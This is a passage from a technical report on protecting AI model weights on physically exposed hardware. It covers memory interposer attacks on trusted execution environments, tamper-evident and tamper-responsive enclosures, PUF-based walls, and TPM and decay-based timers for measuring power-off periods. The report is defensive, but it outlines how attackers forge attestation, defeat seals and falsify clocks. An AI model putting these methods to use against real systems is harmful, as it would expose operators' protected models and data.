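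RAND's *Confidential Computing, Secure Enclaves, and Attestation*, a short reference entry, repeats a company's claim that confidential computing hardware is "tamper-proof against physical access". The 2025 attacks contradict this claim. Each uses an interposer, a small board that fits between a memory module and its slot. An attacker must remove the module to fit the interposer, normally with the power off, so an idle period is a good opportunity. The attack itself happens after the server restarts.

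The interposers exploit the way these TEEs encrypt memory. *TEE Anchor* (2026) explains that encrypting the same data at the same address with the same key always gives the same result. This is also true of the XTS drive encryption described earlier, but memory traffic gives an attacker far more to compare. WireTap and TEE.fail record this traffic, learn what known values look like when encrypted, and use the matches to work out secret keys. Battering RAM changes the signals so that two addresses lead to the same place in memory, which lets the attacker into the protected area.

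| Attack | Equipment and cost | Result | Vendor's reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| WireTap | Recording interposer for DDR4 memory; similar in cost to TEE.fail | Exposed the keys that sign Intel SGX attestation reports | Intel: outside the scope of its protection |
| Battering RAM | Custom interposer for DDR4; under €50 | Read and changed memory protected by Intel SGX; also worked on AMD servers | Intel: out of scope, but an integrity mode on some newer processors helps |
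| TEE.fail | Recording interposer for newer DDR5 memory and a second-hand signal analyser; under $1,000 | Forged Intel attestation reports; extracted signing keys from a program protected by AMD SEV-SNP | Intel: position unchanged. AMD: out of scope, no mitigations planned |

*TEE.fail* has the most direct consequences for AI models. Chuang, Seto and colleagues (2026) built their interposer with tweezers and simple soldering irons, although earlier work had put the cost of such equipment at about $170,000. They extracted an attestation key from an Intel server that had Intel's highest trust status. They could also present an attestation report from NVIDIA hardware in another computer as their own. With these reports, they ran a language model interface that passed NVIDIA's attestation even though it had no TEE protection. A developer who relied on the same reports could release a model's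 key to an unprotected machine.

Schneier (2025), in *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves*, calls TEE.fail a three-minute attack, while *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, a post on an Ethereum research forum, says it takes about 15 minutes. By either estimate, a cleaner would have enough time during a shift. However, the attacker must also take control of the core of the operating system, which is easy for the server's owner but much harder for a cleaner.

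The vendors do not dispute that the attacks work. Intel (2025) says that its server memory encryption offers limited secrecy against physical attackers and no protection against changed or replayed data, and that it had stated this in 2021. It does not plan to list WireTap or Battering RAM in the public catalogue of vulnerabilities. Intel takes the same position in *TEE.fail* (2025), and AMD also treats physical attacks as out of scope in *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025). These positions fit the vendors' assumption that a trustworthy operator guards the server, but as Chuang and colleagues point out, many customers use TEEs precisely because they don't want to trust the operator.

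Guarding the building helps, but it doesn't stop insiders. KU Leuven, the university where part of the Battering RAM team works, names data-centre maintenance staff as possible attackers and says the attack leaves no trace. A software update cannot fix the underlying problem either. Intel has told Chuang and colleagues that an update cannot change the memory encryption on current processors. An older version of SGX, for personal computers, resisted these attacks because its encryption varied with every write. Intel weakened the design when it raised the limit on encrypted memory from 512 MB to 1 TB, and a large language model needs far more than 512 MB.

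A newer attack performs a kind of rollback inside the memory itself. *DDRop* (De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues, 2026) describes an interposer that makes a DDR5 memory module discard chosen writes. The processor later reads the old data, which still decrypt correctly, as if they were new. Earlier DDR5 interposers needed the memory to run more slowly, which an operator might notice, but this one works at full speed and takes minutes to install. It affects TEEs from both Intel and AMD, and attackers can use it to forge attestation reports on Intel TDX. *New DDRop Attack Breaks Intel TDX and AMD SEV-SNP Confidential Computing* (The Hacker News, 2026) notes that the attacker also needs control of the server.

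The inspection robot is a different target because many small computers have their memory soldered to the board, which leaves no slot for an interposer. They also often use Arm processors, which researchers have begun to test. *DisARMed* (Henes, Bowden and colleagues, 2026) describes a memory-aliasing attack, the same general method as Battering RAM, that compromised both Linux and TrustZone, the protected area on many Arm chips. The attack starts from an ordinary program and does not require prior control of the operating system.

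Some TEE users now accept attestation reports only from processors they know are in secure locations, or require proof that the hardware is in a trusted cloud provider's data centre. This works for servers, but unguarded equipment, such as a robot in a shed, needs a chip that can itself resist physical attack. AMD's threat model for its servers excludes such attacks, but in November 2026 the company announced a line of edge AI chips designed to withstand them, according to TechPowerUp's *AMD Advances Built-in Protection from Physical Attacks for Security-Critical Systems*.

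## Can hardware register tampering while it has no power?

A robot can pass every startup check even if a visitor has attached something to its memory or camera cable. A switched-off computer can't monitor its own case, so detecting this takes something physical, such as a seal that stays broken once opened or a small alarm circuit with its own battery. In a newer design, the machine calculates its key from the structure of the enclosure wall, so a damaged wall produces the wrong key at the next start.

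| Design | Effect of a breach while the machine is off | How the owner finds out | What the design depends on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seal | Leaves a mark | Somebody inspects the seal | An inspector who knows what the intact seal looked like |
| Battery-powered enclosure | Erases the key at once | The machine can't decrypt its model | A battery that never runs flat |
| PUF enclosure | Damages the wall that yields the key | The machine derives a wrong key when it next starts | Measurements that stay stable for years |

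### Seals

A numbered sticker across the robot's case screws costs almost nothing. It is tamper-evident, meaning interference leaves a trace somebody can find later, but it doesn't lock or erase anything. A visitor who tears it on Saturday can still copy the drive before the technician notices on Monday.

The technician also has to know which seal should be there, or the visitor can fit a new one. Thales sells hardware security modules (HSMs), hardened devices that store cryptographic keys. According to Thales' *Verifying the Integrity of Your Shipment*, customers should receive a list of serial numbers for the product and its tamper-evident bags before the delivery arrives. They check that every listed bag is present, that there are no extra bags and that each bag's labels cover three sides. Someone who opened the package on the way would therefore need a replacement bag with the right number.

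Petrie and Aarne (2025) write that skilled attackers can apparently defeat some seals from the Cold War. Their report is *Part II* of a series on flexible hardware-enabled guarantees, which proposes AI accelerators that can prove to outsiders how their owners use them. Petrie and Aarne still consider seals useful in data centres, because an attacker would struggle to open a large share of the accelerators unnoticed, especially where cameras run all day. This reasoning doesn't apply to the plant, where a visitor has 61 hours and needs to defeat only one seal.

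### A mesh, a battery and a key that disappears

A tamper-responsive enclosure reacts to tampering before anyone inspects it. Hardware security modules (HSMs) have used such enclosures for decades, and the security standards FIPS 140-3 and Common Criteria require certified HSMs to detect tampering, according to *Anti-Tamper Radio meets Reconfigurable Intelligent Surface for System-Level Tamper Detection* (2025).

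*Secure Physical Enclosures from Covers with Tamper-Resistance* (Immler, Obermaier and colleagues, 2019) describes the version in IBM's 4765 module. A flexible plastic sheet wraps around the whole circuit board. Conductive tracks run back and forth across the sheet on four layers, with no visible gaps, and a hard, opaque resin covers the sheet. A circuit inside continuously measures the tracks' electrical resistance. If a drill or blade cuts a track, the resistance changes and the circuit erases the keys.

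The keys are stored in memory that loses its data without power. A battery powers this memory and the measuring circuit whenever the rest of the module is off. If an AI machine used the same design, the key would decrypt its model. Erasing a 32-byte key would make the encrypted weights unreadable and is much faster than erasing a terabyte of weights.

Enclosures with the same certification can differ considerably. The tracks on the most sensitive layer of IBM's sheet are at most 0.3 millimetres apart. HP's Atalla module has tracks 1 millimetre wide and 1 millimetre apart, and relies partly on contacts that open when someone pries off its covers. One version of the Atalla module nevertheless met level 4 of FIPS 140-2, the highest level of the older standard. It apparently differed from the level 3 version only because it also erased its keys outside a certain temperature range.

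The battery also limits how well the circuit can detect an intrusion. The battery has to last for years, so the circuit must use very little power. *The Past, Present, and Future of Physical Security Enclosures* (Obermaier and Immler, 2018) argues that this conflicts with making sensitive measurements. The erasure circuit can also fail, which would leave the keys in memory for the intruder.

### When the battery runs flat

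Once the battery is empty, the memory loses the key and nothing monitors the mesh. Immler and colleagues note that the module's physical integrity can then no longer be guaranteed. Suppose a spare robot spends a year in storage and its battery fails after eight months. The stored model stays secret because nobody has the key, but at any time in the last four months a visitor could have opened the enclosure, added a device and closed it again without triggering anything.

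When the technician switches the spare on, it can't decrypt its model, just as if someone had broken in. Fitting a new battery and loading a new key would fix this, but it would also give the key to any device a visitor had added. A flat battery therefore calls for the same caution as a real alarm.

Batteries also complicate shipping. The factory has to switch on the monitoring circuit before the module leaves, and vibration or extreme temperatures in transit can set off a false alarm. Manufacturers typically send these modules by priority shipping, in insulated boxes with gel packs. IBM specifies an operating range of 10 to 35°C for the 4765, and an unheated shed could easily fall below 10°C on a winter night.

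*Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) suggests several improvements for AI hardware. One is to keep power connected during shipping. Another is to add a small battery inside the enclosure. If someone removed the larger battery outside, the inner one would trigger the tamper response after a delay long enough for ordinary maintenance. A capacitor, which stores a little charge, could trigger the erasure if the batteries drained unexpectedly fast. A protected battery could also run a clock, which would help an owner work out how long the machine was off.

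### A key made from the wall

An enclosure made from a physically unclonable function (PUF) needs no battery. A PUF turns random manufacturing variations in an object into a key. Many chips already contain PUFs, but these don't reveal whether someone has interfered with the rest of the machine. In 2018 Immler and colleagues presented B-TREPID, a PUF envelope that wraps around the circuit board. Their 2019 design replaces the envelope with covers made by a standard process for flexible circuit boards, so buyers don't depend on one specialised supplier.

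Each cover contains 16 transmitting and 16 receiving electrodes, arranged as a fine mesh. Their overlaps form 256 groups of tiny capacitors. No two covers have exactly the same capacitances, because manufacturing leaves slight differences in the width and roughness of the tracks. A circuit under the cover compares neighbouring groups in pairs, which gives 128 values.

At the factory, the circuit derives a key from these values, encrypts the machine's sensitive data with it and discards the key. It keeps some helper data, which lets it correct small measurement errors later. At each start, the circuit then does the following:

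1. It checks the mesh for broken or short-circuited tracks.
2. It measures the capacitances.
3. It combines the measurements with the helper data to reconstruct the key.
4. It uses the key to decrypt the data and check that nobody has changed them.

While the machine runs, the same sensors monitor the cover, and an alarm erases the decrypted data. While it is off, the key isn't stored anywhere, so a thief can't read it from memory. A visitor who drills through the cover permanently changes the capacitances, so step 1 should fail on Monday even if nobody sees the hole. If it doesn't, step 3 should produce a wrong key. Either way, the robot can't decrypt its model, though nobody can tell from the damage whether the visitor came on Friday or Sunday.

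### What a drill does to the key

Immler and colleagues made 115 covers, measured them all and drilled into several. Even a hole 0.3 millimetres wide always cut at least one transmitting and one receiving electrode. The team had to switch off the check for broken tracks to see how the hole affected the key.

In one test, a hole near the start of an electrode shifted all but one of the 128 values far enough to change the result. A hole in the middle of an electrode did less damage but still changed 47 values. The team expects any hole of this size to destroy at least 23. Each value contributes at least 3.46 bits of unpredictability, so an intruder who read all the others would still lack:

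23 × 3.46 ≈ 80 bits

Guessing 80 bits could take about 10^24 attempts. A thinner drill does less damage, and a 0.1-millimetre hole might miss the electrodes. But drills that thin are short. The team estimates that a drill must be at least 0.5 millimetres wide to reach the circuit board, 7.4 millimetres below the surface of the cover.

The figure of 80 bits is too optimistic on its own, because the helper data used for error correction can also be useful to an intruder. Temperature, humidity and age all change the capacitances slightly, and without error correction the robot might fail to start on a cold morning. But error correction doesn't distinguish changes caused by cold from changes caused by a drill, so it may also correct some of the values that drilling altered. *The Wiretap Channel for Capacitive PUF-Based Security Enclosures* (2022) calls this a dilemma, since the wall has to be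 both sensitive to attacks and tolerant of its environment.

Maringer and Hiller (2025), in *Information Theoretic Analysis of PUF-Based Tamper Protection*, calculate how many cells the wall needs. They assume an attacker destroys some of the cells, reads the rest and uses the helper data to look for the key. In one practical scenario, a wall needs at least 459 cells to reach 128-bit security, a common standard for encryption keys. They show that 1,400 cells are enough under two sets of assumptions, in which the attack destroys 18% or 36% of the cells.

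The 2019 cover produces only 128 values, but it extracts more information from each one than the 459-cell scenario assumes, so the comparison is rough. Maringer and Hiller also prove that earlier helper-data schemes cannot reach the required security level without revealing something about the key. The drilling tests are good evidence that a hole changes the wall, but they don't rule out an expert recovering the key afterwards.

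### Repairs and slow responses

An attacker with a weekend can also try to repair the damage. In a mesh that measures resistance, they could measure a track and replace it with a matching resistor, which Immler and colleagues say would be difficult to detect. The capacitances in the newer covers are harder to imitate because they are tiny and depend on the tracks and on nearby layers and objects. After the first drilling tests, the team considered an attack without repairs improbable, so the quality of a repair is one of the main things an evaluator would need to test.

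PUF enclosures are also slow to measure. Petrie and Aarne say deriving a key might take seconds, while active sensors respond in about a millisecond. The delay hardly matters while the power is off, because there is no key to steal until the machine has measured the wall. Once the machine is running, however, an intruder who broke through could read the key before a slow measurement detected the breach, so the enclosure also needs fast sensors.

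The key is still briefly exposed each time the machine starts, because the machine has to move it along wires and hold it in a chip to use it. A laboratory might read it there with fine probes or a laser. Petrie and Aarne suggest arranging the enclosure so that nobody can reach those wires without first destroying the PUF.

### Restoring trust after an alarm

An enclosure that keeps intruders out also prevents inspectors from checking the hardware inside. In the nShield Edge, a small HSM described in Entrust's documentation, *Physical Security*, the internal module is covered in epoxy resin that would show signs of tampering, but nobody can inspect the resin because a security seal protects the case around it.

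The same problem is worse for a robot with a PUF enclosure. If the robot derives the wrong key, a visitor may have drilled through the enclosure, but someone may also have dropped the robot, or the cover may have aged more than its designers expected. The technician can't open the enclosure to find out without destroying the evidence. Restoring the model from a reference copy might not help either, because the files may not have been altered.

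Fitting a new cover gives the robot a new key but doesn't remove anything a visitor left inside. If the technician fits the cover in the shed without examining the board, the new enclosure will protect the visitor's device too. FORTRESS, Garb's HSM design with a PUF envelope, includes procedures for shipping and for generating new keys. These make replacing the cover practical, but someone trustworthy still has to inspect the hardware before closing it up. For the plant, the sensible course is to send the suspect robot to a workshop and put another robot on its round.

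### Enclosing an AI accelerator

Most research on tamper protection concerns small, low-power devices such as smart cards. O'Gara and colleagues report that existing techniques have had little testing on the high-performance chips that train AI models, and adapting them may take substantial work.

Heat is the most obvious difficulty. Petrie and Aarne say one NVIDIA B200 chip can produce up to 1,200 watts, about as much as a small electric heater. If the enclosure wall runs between the chip and its cooling plate, it has to be very thin and conduct heat well. If the wall surrounds both, the heat has to cross it some other way.

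Air cooling requires openings through which an attacker could insert a probe. Petrie and Aarne suggest passing the air through metal foam that leaves no straight path to the inside. Sensors could measure how radio waves travel through the foam and detect a change in its shape. Tests of one radio-based prototype have so far used only metal probes, so its ability to detect probes made of other materials is uncertain.

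In a liquid-cooled machine, pipes could carry coolant through the wall, perhaps with a similar barrier inside them. Or the coolant could circulate in a closed loop inside the enclosure and pass its heat to a second loop at the wall, so no liquid would have to cross. Power and data cables still have to enter. An intruder can tap a data cable outside the wall without touching the enclosure, so the accelerators also need to encrypt what they send to one another.

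The designer must also decide how much to enclose. A wall around one chip is a small target, and an attacker might need specialised laboratory equipment to get past it. A wall around a whole rack is probably quicker to develop, because it doesn't have to fit a particular chip. It could also cover the memory modules and so keep out the interposers described in the previous section. But a single breach would expose every accelerator in the rack, and a larger wall has more places where a flaw could occur.

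Maintenance is another argument against large enclosures, because opening one for a repair undermines its purpose. Suppose each accelerator has a 2% chance of failing in a year, independently of the others. The chance of at least one failure is:

1 − 0.98^n

If one accelerator has a 2% chance of failing within a year, the chance of at least one failure is about 8% for a tray of four and about 77% for a rack of 72. An owner who sealed the rack would probably have to decide within a year whether to open it. Petrie and Aarne suggest including spare accelerators. If the rack could work with any four of its 72 accelerators broken, the chance of too many failures in a year would fall to about 1.5%. Working around failed accelerators is easier when they all connect through central switches than when they form a grid, as Google's TPU chips do, because a failed chip in a grid disrupts the routes between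 others.

False alarms also add up as the number of enclosures grows. If a data centre had 10,000 enclosures and each gave a false alarm once in ten years, its staff would deal with almost three a day. O'Gara and colleagues warn that even a low rate of false alarms could interrupt training. The harm also depends on what the alarm does. Erasing a key is an inconvenience if the owner has a safe copy, but some proposals for enforcing rules on AI developers would have an alarm permanently destroy the chip, for example with a surge of high voltage.

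A PUF enclosure offers less protection when copies of the data it protects exist elsewhere. Petrie and Aarne discuss using the PUF key to encrypt firmware that an accelerator can't run without. A sophisticated attacker would need to obtain that firmware only once, perhaps from a dishonest employee of the manufacturer, to unlock every accelerator they had. An enclosure in the data centre likewise can't protect a model's weights if an unencrypted backup is stored elsewhere.

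Petrie and Aarne conclude that the best enclosures are very difficult to defeat, going by the public literature, but that states can probably compromise them. They do not know what it would cost a state to defeat each additional device. In April 2025 they counted four devices on sale with the top FIPS 140 rating, from IBM and Private Machines. None had been publicly broken, although an older IBM module had been. The makers publish little about how the protections work, so the lack of a public break is weak evidence of strength.

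### What operators use and what SL5 would require

Apple combines inspection with a tamper switch in its Private Cloud Compute servers, which handle AI requests too demanding for its phones and computers. According to its June 2024 announcement, Apple takes high-resolution images of each server's components before it seals the server and activates the switch. It checks the server again at the data centre, and an outside observer monitors the process. The images show inspectors what should be inside, which gives them a chance of noticing an added part. However, a switch is a simpler sensor than a mesh, and one that detects an open lid can miss a hole cut elsewhere in the case.

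The draft SL5 standard by Thiergart and colleagues goes further and would require comprehensive tamper protection for accelerators that handle the most sensitive models. The protection would have to cover every place where confidential data exist unencrypted, including the compute cores and the accelerator's memory, not only the part that stores the keys. Each organisation could choose its own mechanism, so the draft doesn't require a battery, a mesh or a PUF. It mentions erasing sensitive data as one possible response to tampering.

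Buyers can't add most tamper protection later, so the draft recommends that organisations include it in their purchase contracts and raise it with chip makers while a chip is still being designed. It also recommends that chip makers protect the design and manufacturing stages, because an attacker who alters a chip at the factory can bypass every later defence.

The draft also calls for physical inspection of critical hardware before first use and periodically afterwards, with methods such as X-rays, material analysis and electrical tests. X-rays could let inspectors look for added parts without opening an enclosure. They may be less useful for checking the enclosure's wall. The sheet around IBM's module, for example, makes its tracks hard to see on an X-ray to keep attackers from planning a route between them.

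## How can one find out how long the power was off?

A damaged enclosure doesn't show when the damage happened, but the time the robot spent without power is the longest that somebody could have worked on it while it was off. When the robot restarts, it can calculate this time by subtracting the recorded time of its last shutdown from the current time on its clock, though a visitor may be able to falsify both.

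### Why the machine's clock is not enough

A real-time clock keeps the date while the machine is off, but only until its battery runs down. *Persistent Clocks for Batteryless Sensing Devices* (Hester, Tobias and colleagues, 2016) says that such a clock could in theory run for decades on a coin cell but rarely does, because harsh conditions and poor charging circuits wear the cell out.

Setting the clock back can also hide most of the time the power was off. Suppose the technician switches the robot off at 1 p.m. on Friday, five hours before locking it in the shed, and switches it on again 66 hours later, at 7 a.m. on Monday. If the visitor set the clock back by 60 hours, the robot would calculate that it had been off for only six hours.

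A network connection gives the robot the correct time on Monday, but not the time when the power failed. For that, the robot needs a record from Friday, usually a log on the same drive that the visitor could edit. After a sudden power cut, the log's last entry may also be several minutes too early. Connecting to the network can destroy evidence, because the 60-hour error disappears if the robot's software corrects the clock. The software should first record the size of the error somewhere safe.

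### What a TPM records

The TPM also keeps time, but only while it has power. The Trusted Computing Group's *Trusted Platform Module Library Part 1* (2019), the industry standard for these chips, defines five readings.

| Reading | Meaning | How software can change it |
|---|---|---|
| Time | Milliseconds since the chip's timing circuit last gained power | It can only adjust the speed, within limits |
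| Clock | Total powered time, unless software has moved it forward | Forwards, with the right authorisation; back to zero only by clearing the TPM for a new owner |
| Reset count | Number of full restarts | Back to zero only by clearing the TPM |
| Restart count | Wake-ups from sleep, and some similar events, since the last full restart | A full restart sets it to zero |
| Safe | Whether the clock might be repeating values it has already reported | It cannot set this directly |

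On Linux, the *tpm2_readclock* command from tpm2-tools displays these readings. The *tpm2_gettime* command, documented by Arch Linux, also returns a signature, so a distant server can check that the readings came from the robot's TPM. The server should send a new random number each time for the TPM to sign with the readings, so that a visitor can't replay an old reply.

The TPM clock stops when the power goes off, so comparing it with a clock that kept running gives the off-time:

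off-time = (change in trusted outside time) − (change in TPM clock)

The outside time can come from the plant's server, or from the technician's watch in a shed with no connection. Suppose the server took one reading at 7 a.m. on Thursday and another when the robot started on Monday.

| | Thursday, 07:00 | Monday, 07:00 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outside time | | | 96 hours |
| TPM clock | 1,200 hours | 1,230 hours | 30 hours |
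| Reset count | 41 | 43 | 2 |

The robot was off for 96 − 30 = 66 hours, which matches the technician's account. But the technician planned only one restart, on Monday morning, and the TPM counted two. Somebody may have switched the robot on over the weekend. Or the robot may have crashed and restarted on Thursday night, since the counter doesn't record when a restart happened. If somebody did switch it on over the weekend, the 66 hours are the total of two periods without power.

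The formula usually counts sleep as off-time too, because sleeping and waking normally interrupts the TPM clock. The restart count helps to distinguish sleep from being powered off, which matters because a sleeping robot still has its drive key in memory.

### How accurate the answer is

The standard allows the TPM clock to run up to 15% fast or slow. In the example, a reading of 30 hours could mean that the robot was on for 26 to 35 hours and off for 61 to 70. The error depends on how long the machine was on, so if the robot had run for only three hours between readings, the uncertainty would be about half an hour either way, even after a month in storage. An operator can reduce the uncertainty by comparing the TPM clock with outside time while the robot is running and correcting for that chip's usual error.

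Sudden power cuts add another error. The TPM saves its clock to permanent memory at intervals, and the standard allows up to 2^22 milliseconds, or about 70 minutes, between saves. If somebody pulls out the battery just before a save, the clock goes back to its last saved value and loses up to 70 minutes, which the formula then counts as off-time. A proper shutdown avoids this loss by saving the clock first.

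The Trusted Computing Group describes how an attacker can exploit this to effectively stop the clock, by switching a machine on briefly and cutting the power before the next save. On a chip that saves every 70 minutes, a visitor could run the robot for an hour on Saturday without advancing the saved clock. The reset count would still go up. When the robot started on Monday, the "safe" reading would also show that the power had been cut suddenly, but only until the clock's next save, so the robot has to take its readings as soon as it starts.

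Moving the clock forward hides an absence more effectively. Someone with the owner's authorisation for the TPM could advance the clock by 60 hours, and the formula would give an off-time of six hours. The same authorisation lets an attacker change the clock's speed, for a combined error of about 32%, but they have little reason to do that when they can change the clock itself. Robot owners should therefore keep this authorisation off the robot.

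Ordinary software can cause the same problem by accident. Under the standard, software is expected to move the TPM clock forward after each start to make up for the time the power was off. If the robot does this, the clock stays close to real time and the formula gives almost no off-time. The operator has to take the reading before the adjustment or leave the clock unadjusted. The time reading is a partial check because software can't move it forward. If it shows two hours when the technician arrives at seven, the robot started at about five.

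The numbers here come from the 2019 version of the standard. The group was still correcting that version in August 2026 (*Errata for TCG Trusted Platform Module Library*, 2026) and has since published a newer one (Help Net Security, *New TCG guidance gives buyers a way to test PQC-ready TPM claims*).

### Tampering that leaves the readings unchanged

Suppose the visitor never switches the robot on, but removes the drive on Saturday, uses their own laptop to edit an unencrypted model stored on it, and puts the drive back on Sunday. The TPM has no power throughout, so on Monday it reports 30 hours of use and one restart, as planned. These readings are accurate, but they measure only the robot's power and can't show what happened to the drive.

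The readings also depend on the TPM being intact. In its analysis of the clock, the Trusted Computing Group assumes that nobody physically attacks the chip. If the TPM is a separate chip on the circuit board, a visitor might be able to power only that chip while the rest of the robot is off. Its clock would then advance and make the power-off period look shorter, though starting the chip this way should raise one of its counters.

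### Telling time from fading memory

The TPM method needs a trusted clock somewhere else. Some devices have neither a battery nor a reliable connection, and researchers have looked for ways to let them estimate an absence on their own. *TARDIS* (Rahmati, Salajegheh and colleagues, 2012) describes a method that needs only software and the SRAM that small processors already contain. It works like an hourglass:

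1. While the chip has power, a program sets a block of memory cells to 1 and stores the chip's temperature.
2. The power goes off. Charge left in a capacitor preserves the cells for a while, but its voltage slowly falls.
3. Each cell loses its value when the voltage drops below that cell's minimum. Because of manufacturing differences, the minimum ranges from about 50 to 150 millivolts.
4. When the power returns, each cell that lost its value settles at 1 or 0, whichever that cell favours. About half favour 0.
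5. The program counts the zeros and looks up the elapsed time in a table, allowing for the temperature.

A block that has lost everything therefore contains about 50% zeros, and more time without power does not change that. With a 10-microfarad (µF) capacitor at 26°C, the first cells changed after 175 seconds and the last after 225. Between those times, the number of zeros gives an estimate of how long the power was off. If the program finds no zeros, it can report only that the power was off for less than 175 seconds. If it finds about 50%, it can report only that the power was off for more than 225 seconds, so it could not distinguish a short break from a weekend for the robot in the shed.

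A larger capacitor stretches the scale, because the voltage falls more slowly:

fall in voltage per second = current drawn ÷ capacitance

Rahmati and colleagues measured how the voltage fell with larger capacitors and calculated when the memory would fade.

| Capacitor | First cells change after | All cells have changed after a further |
|---|---|---|
| 10 µF | 175 seconds | 50 seconds |
| 100 µF | 19 minutes | 14 minutes |
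| 1,000 µF | 3 hours 15 minutes | 2 hours 38 minutes |
| 10,000 µF | About 40 hours | At least 15 hours; the test was interrupted |

With the largest capacitor, the robot could distinguish a weekend from a night, but not one hour from 39 hours, because no cell changes before 40 hours. Several timers with different capacitors could cover both short and long outages.

In tests without an added capacitor, warming the chip from 28°C to 50°C made the memory fade about 80% sooner. Three chips of the same model gave closely matching results, so a manufacturer might not need to calibrate each chip.

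### Making an absence look shorter

TARDIS was designed for smartcards and radio tags, which get their power from a card reader. In one attack, researchers extracted the secret key from a type of public transport card by querying it about ten times a second for seven hours. A card that can detect that little time has passed since its last query can refuse to answer, so an attacker who wants to keep querying it would try to make the time seem longer. A visitor to the shed would want the time to seem shorter, because a short outage looks less suspicious.

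Rahmati and colleagues consider four attacks. The middle column applies them to an absence.

| Attack | Measured absence | Suggested defence |
|---|---|---|
| Cool the chip | Looks shorter | Look for unexpected changes in temperature |
| Heat the chip | Looks longer | Look for unexpected changes in temperature |
| Heat and cool it in turn, so that it ends at its original temperature | Looks shorter or longer, depending on which effect is greater | A fuse that reacts to high temperatures |
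| Supply a voltage too low to start the chip but high enough to preserve its memory | Looks shorter, because the timer stops | None; the team expected the attack to be difficult |

These defences would work less well on an unattended robot. The chip can't measure its temperature while it has no power, so it can only compare the temperatures before and after the outage. A visitor could cool the robot on Friday night and let it warm up again by Monday. The fuse would not react, because the chip never got hot.

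A visitor who has opened the robot could also supply a low voltage more easily, by attaching wires and a steady power supply. The team expected difficulty with cards because a card reader supplies power by radio, and the voltage that reaches the card changes with distance and surroundings.

The visitor could more simply reset the timer by switching the robot on at ten on Sunday evening and then off again, since the program would set every cell back to 1. On Monday morning the timer would measure nine hours instead of 66. A TPM would show the extra restart, so using both works better than using the timer alone.

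### Timing with a capacitor

Hester and colleagues, a team that included several of the people behind TARDIS, later replaced the memory cells with a separate capacitor. Their device, CusTARD, charges the capacitor to a known voltage while it has power and measures what is left at the next start. The time follows from a standard formula:

time = R × C × ln(starting voltage ÷ remaining voltage)

R is the resistance through which the capacitor discharges, C is its capacitance and ln is the natural logarithm. If R × C is 10 seconds and the voltage has fallen from 3 volts to 0.3, the power was off for 10 × ln(10), or about 23 seconds.

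The team tested intervals of up to 40 seconds, seven times each, and found a mean error below 10%. With a suitable ceramic capacitor, temperature changed the rate of discharge by at most 0.2%, so cooling is a much weaker attack here than on TARDIS. The team also ran two real-time clock chips from a small capacitor. The chips kept more precise time, but one stopped after 2.1 seconds and the other after 19 seconds.

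However, an attacker with physical access can remove the capacitor or change its voltage. Recharging it just before the robot restarts would make a weekend without power look like a few seconds. Hester and colleagues point out that this attack would be expensive on hundreds of devices, but a visitor to the plant may need to do it only once.

Capacitors also lose capacitance as they age, so they discharge faster and make absences look longer. *Magnetic Tunnel Junctions for Timekeeping in Intermittent Computing Systems* (Maruszewski, Duffee and colleagues, 2026) cites research in which repeated charging and discharging reduced capacitance by as much as half in a year. If the capacitor in the example lost 20% of its capacitance, an absence of 23 seconds would look like 29. The effect should be much smaller in a robot that restarts once a day than in a sensor that restarts thousands of times.

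### Timing with magnets

Maruszewski and colleagues compared several capacitor timers, and the best had ranges of about 91 to 102 seconds. In July 2026 they proposed an alternative called FLINT, which measures time with magnetic tunnel junctions. Each junction is a tiny memory cell with two magnetic layers. One layer's magnetic direction is fixed, and the other's can flip. The cell's electrical resistance depends on whether the two directions match.

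FLINT measures how long the power was off using memory cells that are deliberately unreliable. Cells of this type normally keep their state for years. Before the power goes off, a short pulse sets 16,384 of them to the same state. Heat then flips them at random, one by one, without using any power. The resistance of the whole group changes smoothly as more cells flip, and at the next start the device converts that resistance into the time elapsed.

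The average time before a cell flips depends on an energy barrier:

average time = t₀ × e^(barrier ÷ thermal energy)

Here t₀ is a constant, and thermal energy is proportional to absolute temperature. A barrier 23 times the thermal energy gives an average time of 9.74 seconds, and raising it to 24 times gives 26.5 seconds. Each further step multiplies the average by about 2.7, so at 34 times it is nearly a week. A manufacturer can therefore extend the timer's range from seconds to days by changing the cells slightly, without making the device larger or increasing its energy use.

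| Absence | Error | Approximate error in time |
|---|---|---|
| 938 seconds, with four groups of cells | Within 10% | 94 seconds |
| 12 hours | 2.2% | 16 minutes |
| 7 days | 2.3% | 4 hours |

An error of 2.3% on the robot's 66 hours would be about an hour and a half, which is smaller than the error in the uncorrected TPM calculation. But these results come from simulations. Maruszewski and colleagues checked their model against 21 real cells, which they set to flip after an average of either 10 seconds or 25 milliseconds. The model matched those cells well, but the 12-hour and seven-day figures depend on the model also holding for cells thousands of times slower.

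Temperature is a more serious problem over a weekend. By the formula above, cooling a timer with a barrier of 34 from 20°C to 10°C makes its cells flip about 3.3 times more slowly, so an absence of 66 hours would look like 20 hours. FLINT can correct for temperature, but it can't record how the temperature changed while the power was off. If the shed was cold all weekend and warmed up just before the technician arrived, the correction would use the wrong temperature. An attacker could produce the same error with a portable cooler. A strong magnet might also disturb the cells, since the same technology can serve as a magnetic sensor.

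### What an AI machine would need

The memory, capacitor and magnetic timers were all built for smartcards, radio tags or sensors without batteries, and none of the experiments involved a machine running AI models. A sensor's timer may need to show whether a reading is a minute old, but a robot's owner needs to measure periods without power that last hours, days or months, and has to assume that somebody may have tried to falsify the result.

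Some of the limits on these designs don't apply to a robot. Maruszewski and colleagues calculate that a capacitor timer would need 14.6 millifarads and 65 millijoules to cover seven days, which is impractical for a tiny sensor but easy for a robot whose battery drives its motors. The battery-powered clock inside a tamper-responsive enclosure, mentioned in the previous section, would probably still be better, with a decay timer as a backup for when the battery fails.

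The backup would need its own small chip, because a robot's main computer drains leftover charge quickly and its startup programs may overwrite the memory before anything can count the zeros. The chip, its capacitor and its temperature sensor would have to be inside the enclosure, where a visitor could not attach wires or replace parts. A sensor that could record the highest and lowest temperatures while the power was off would help reveal heating and cooling.

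The result also has to reach the operator unchanged. Even a perfect timer would be useless if altered software on the robot could report "six hours" regardless of the reading. The timer chip would have to use its own key to sign both its reading and a fresh number from the server, much as a TPM does. Its designers would then have to test it over whole weekends and winters, with an attacker trying to shorten the measured time. Calibration alone would take at least 20 weeks for one real seven-day timer if it averaged 20 complete runs, as FLINT's simulated calibration does.

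## What should defenders assume when they cannot know how long it was off?

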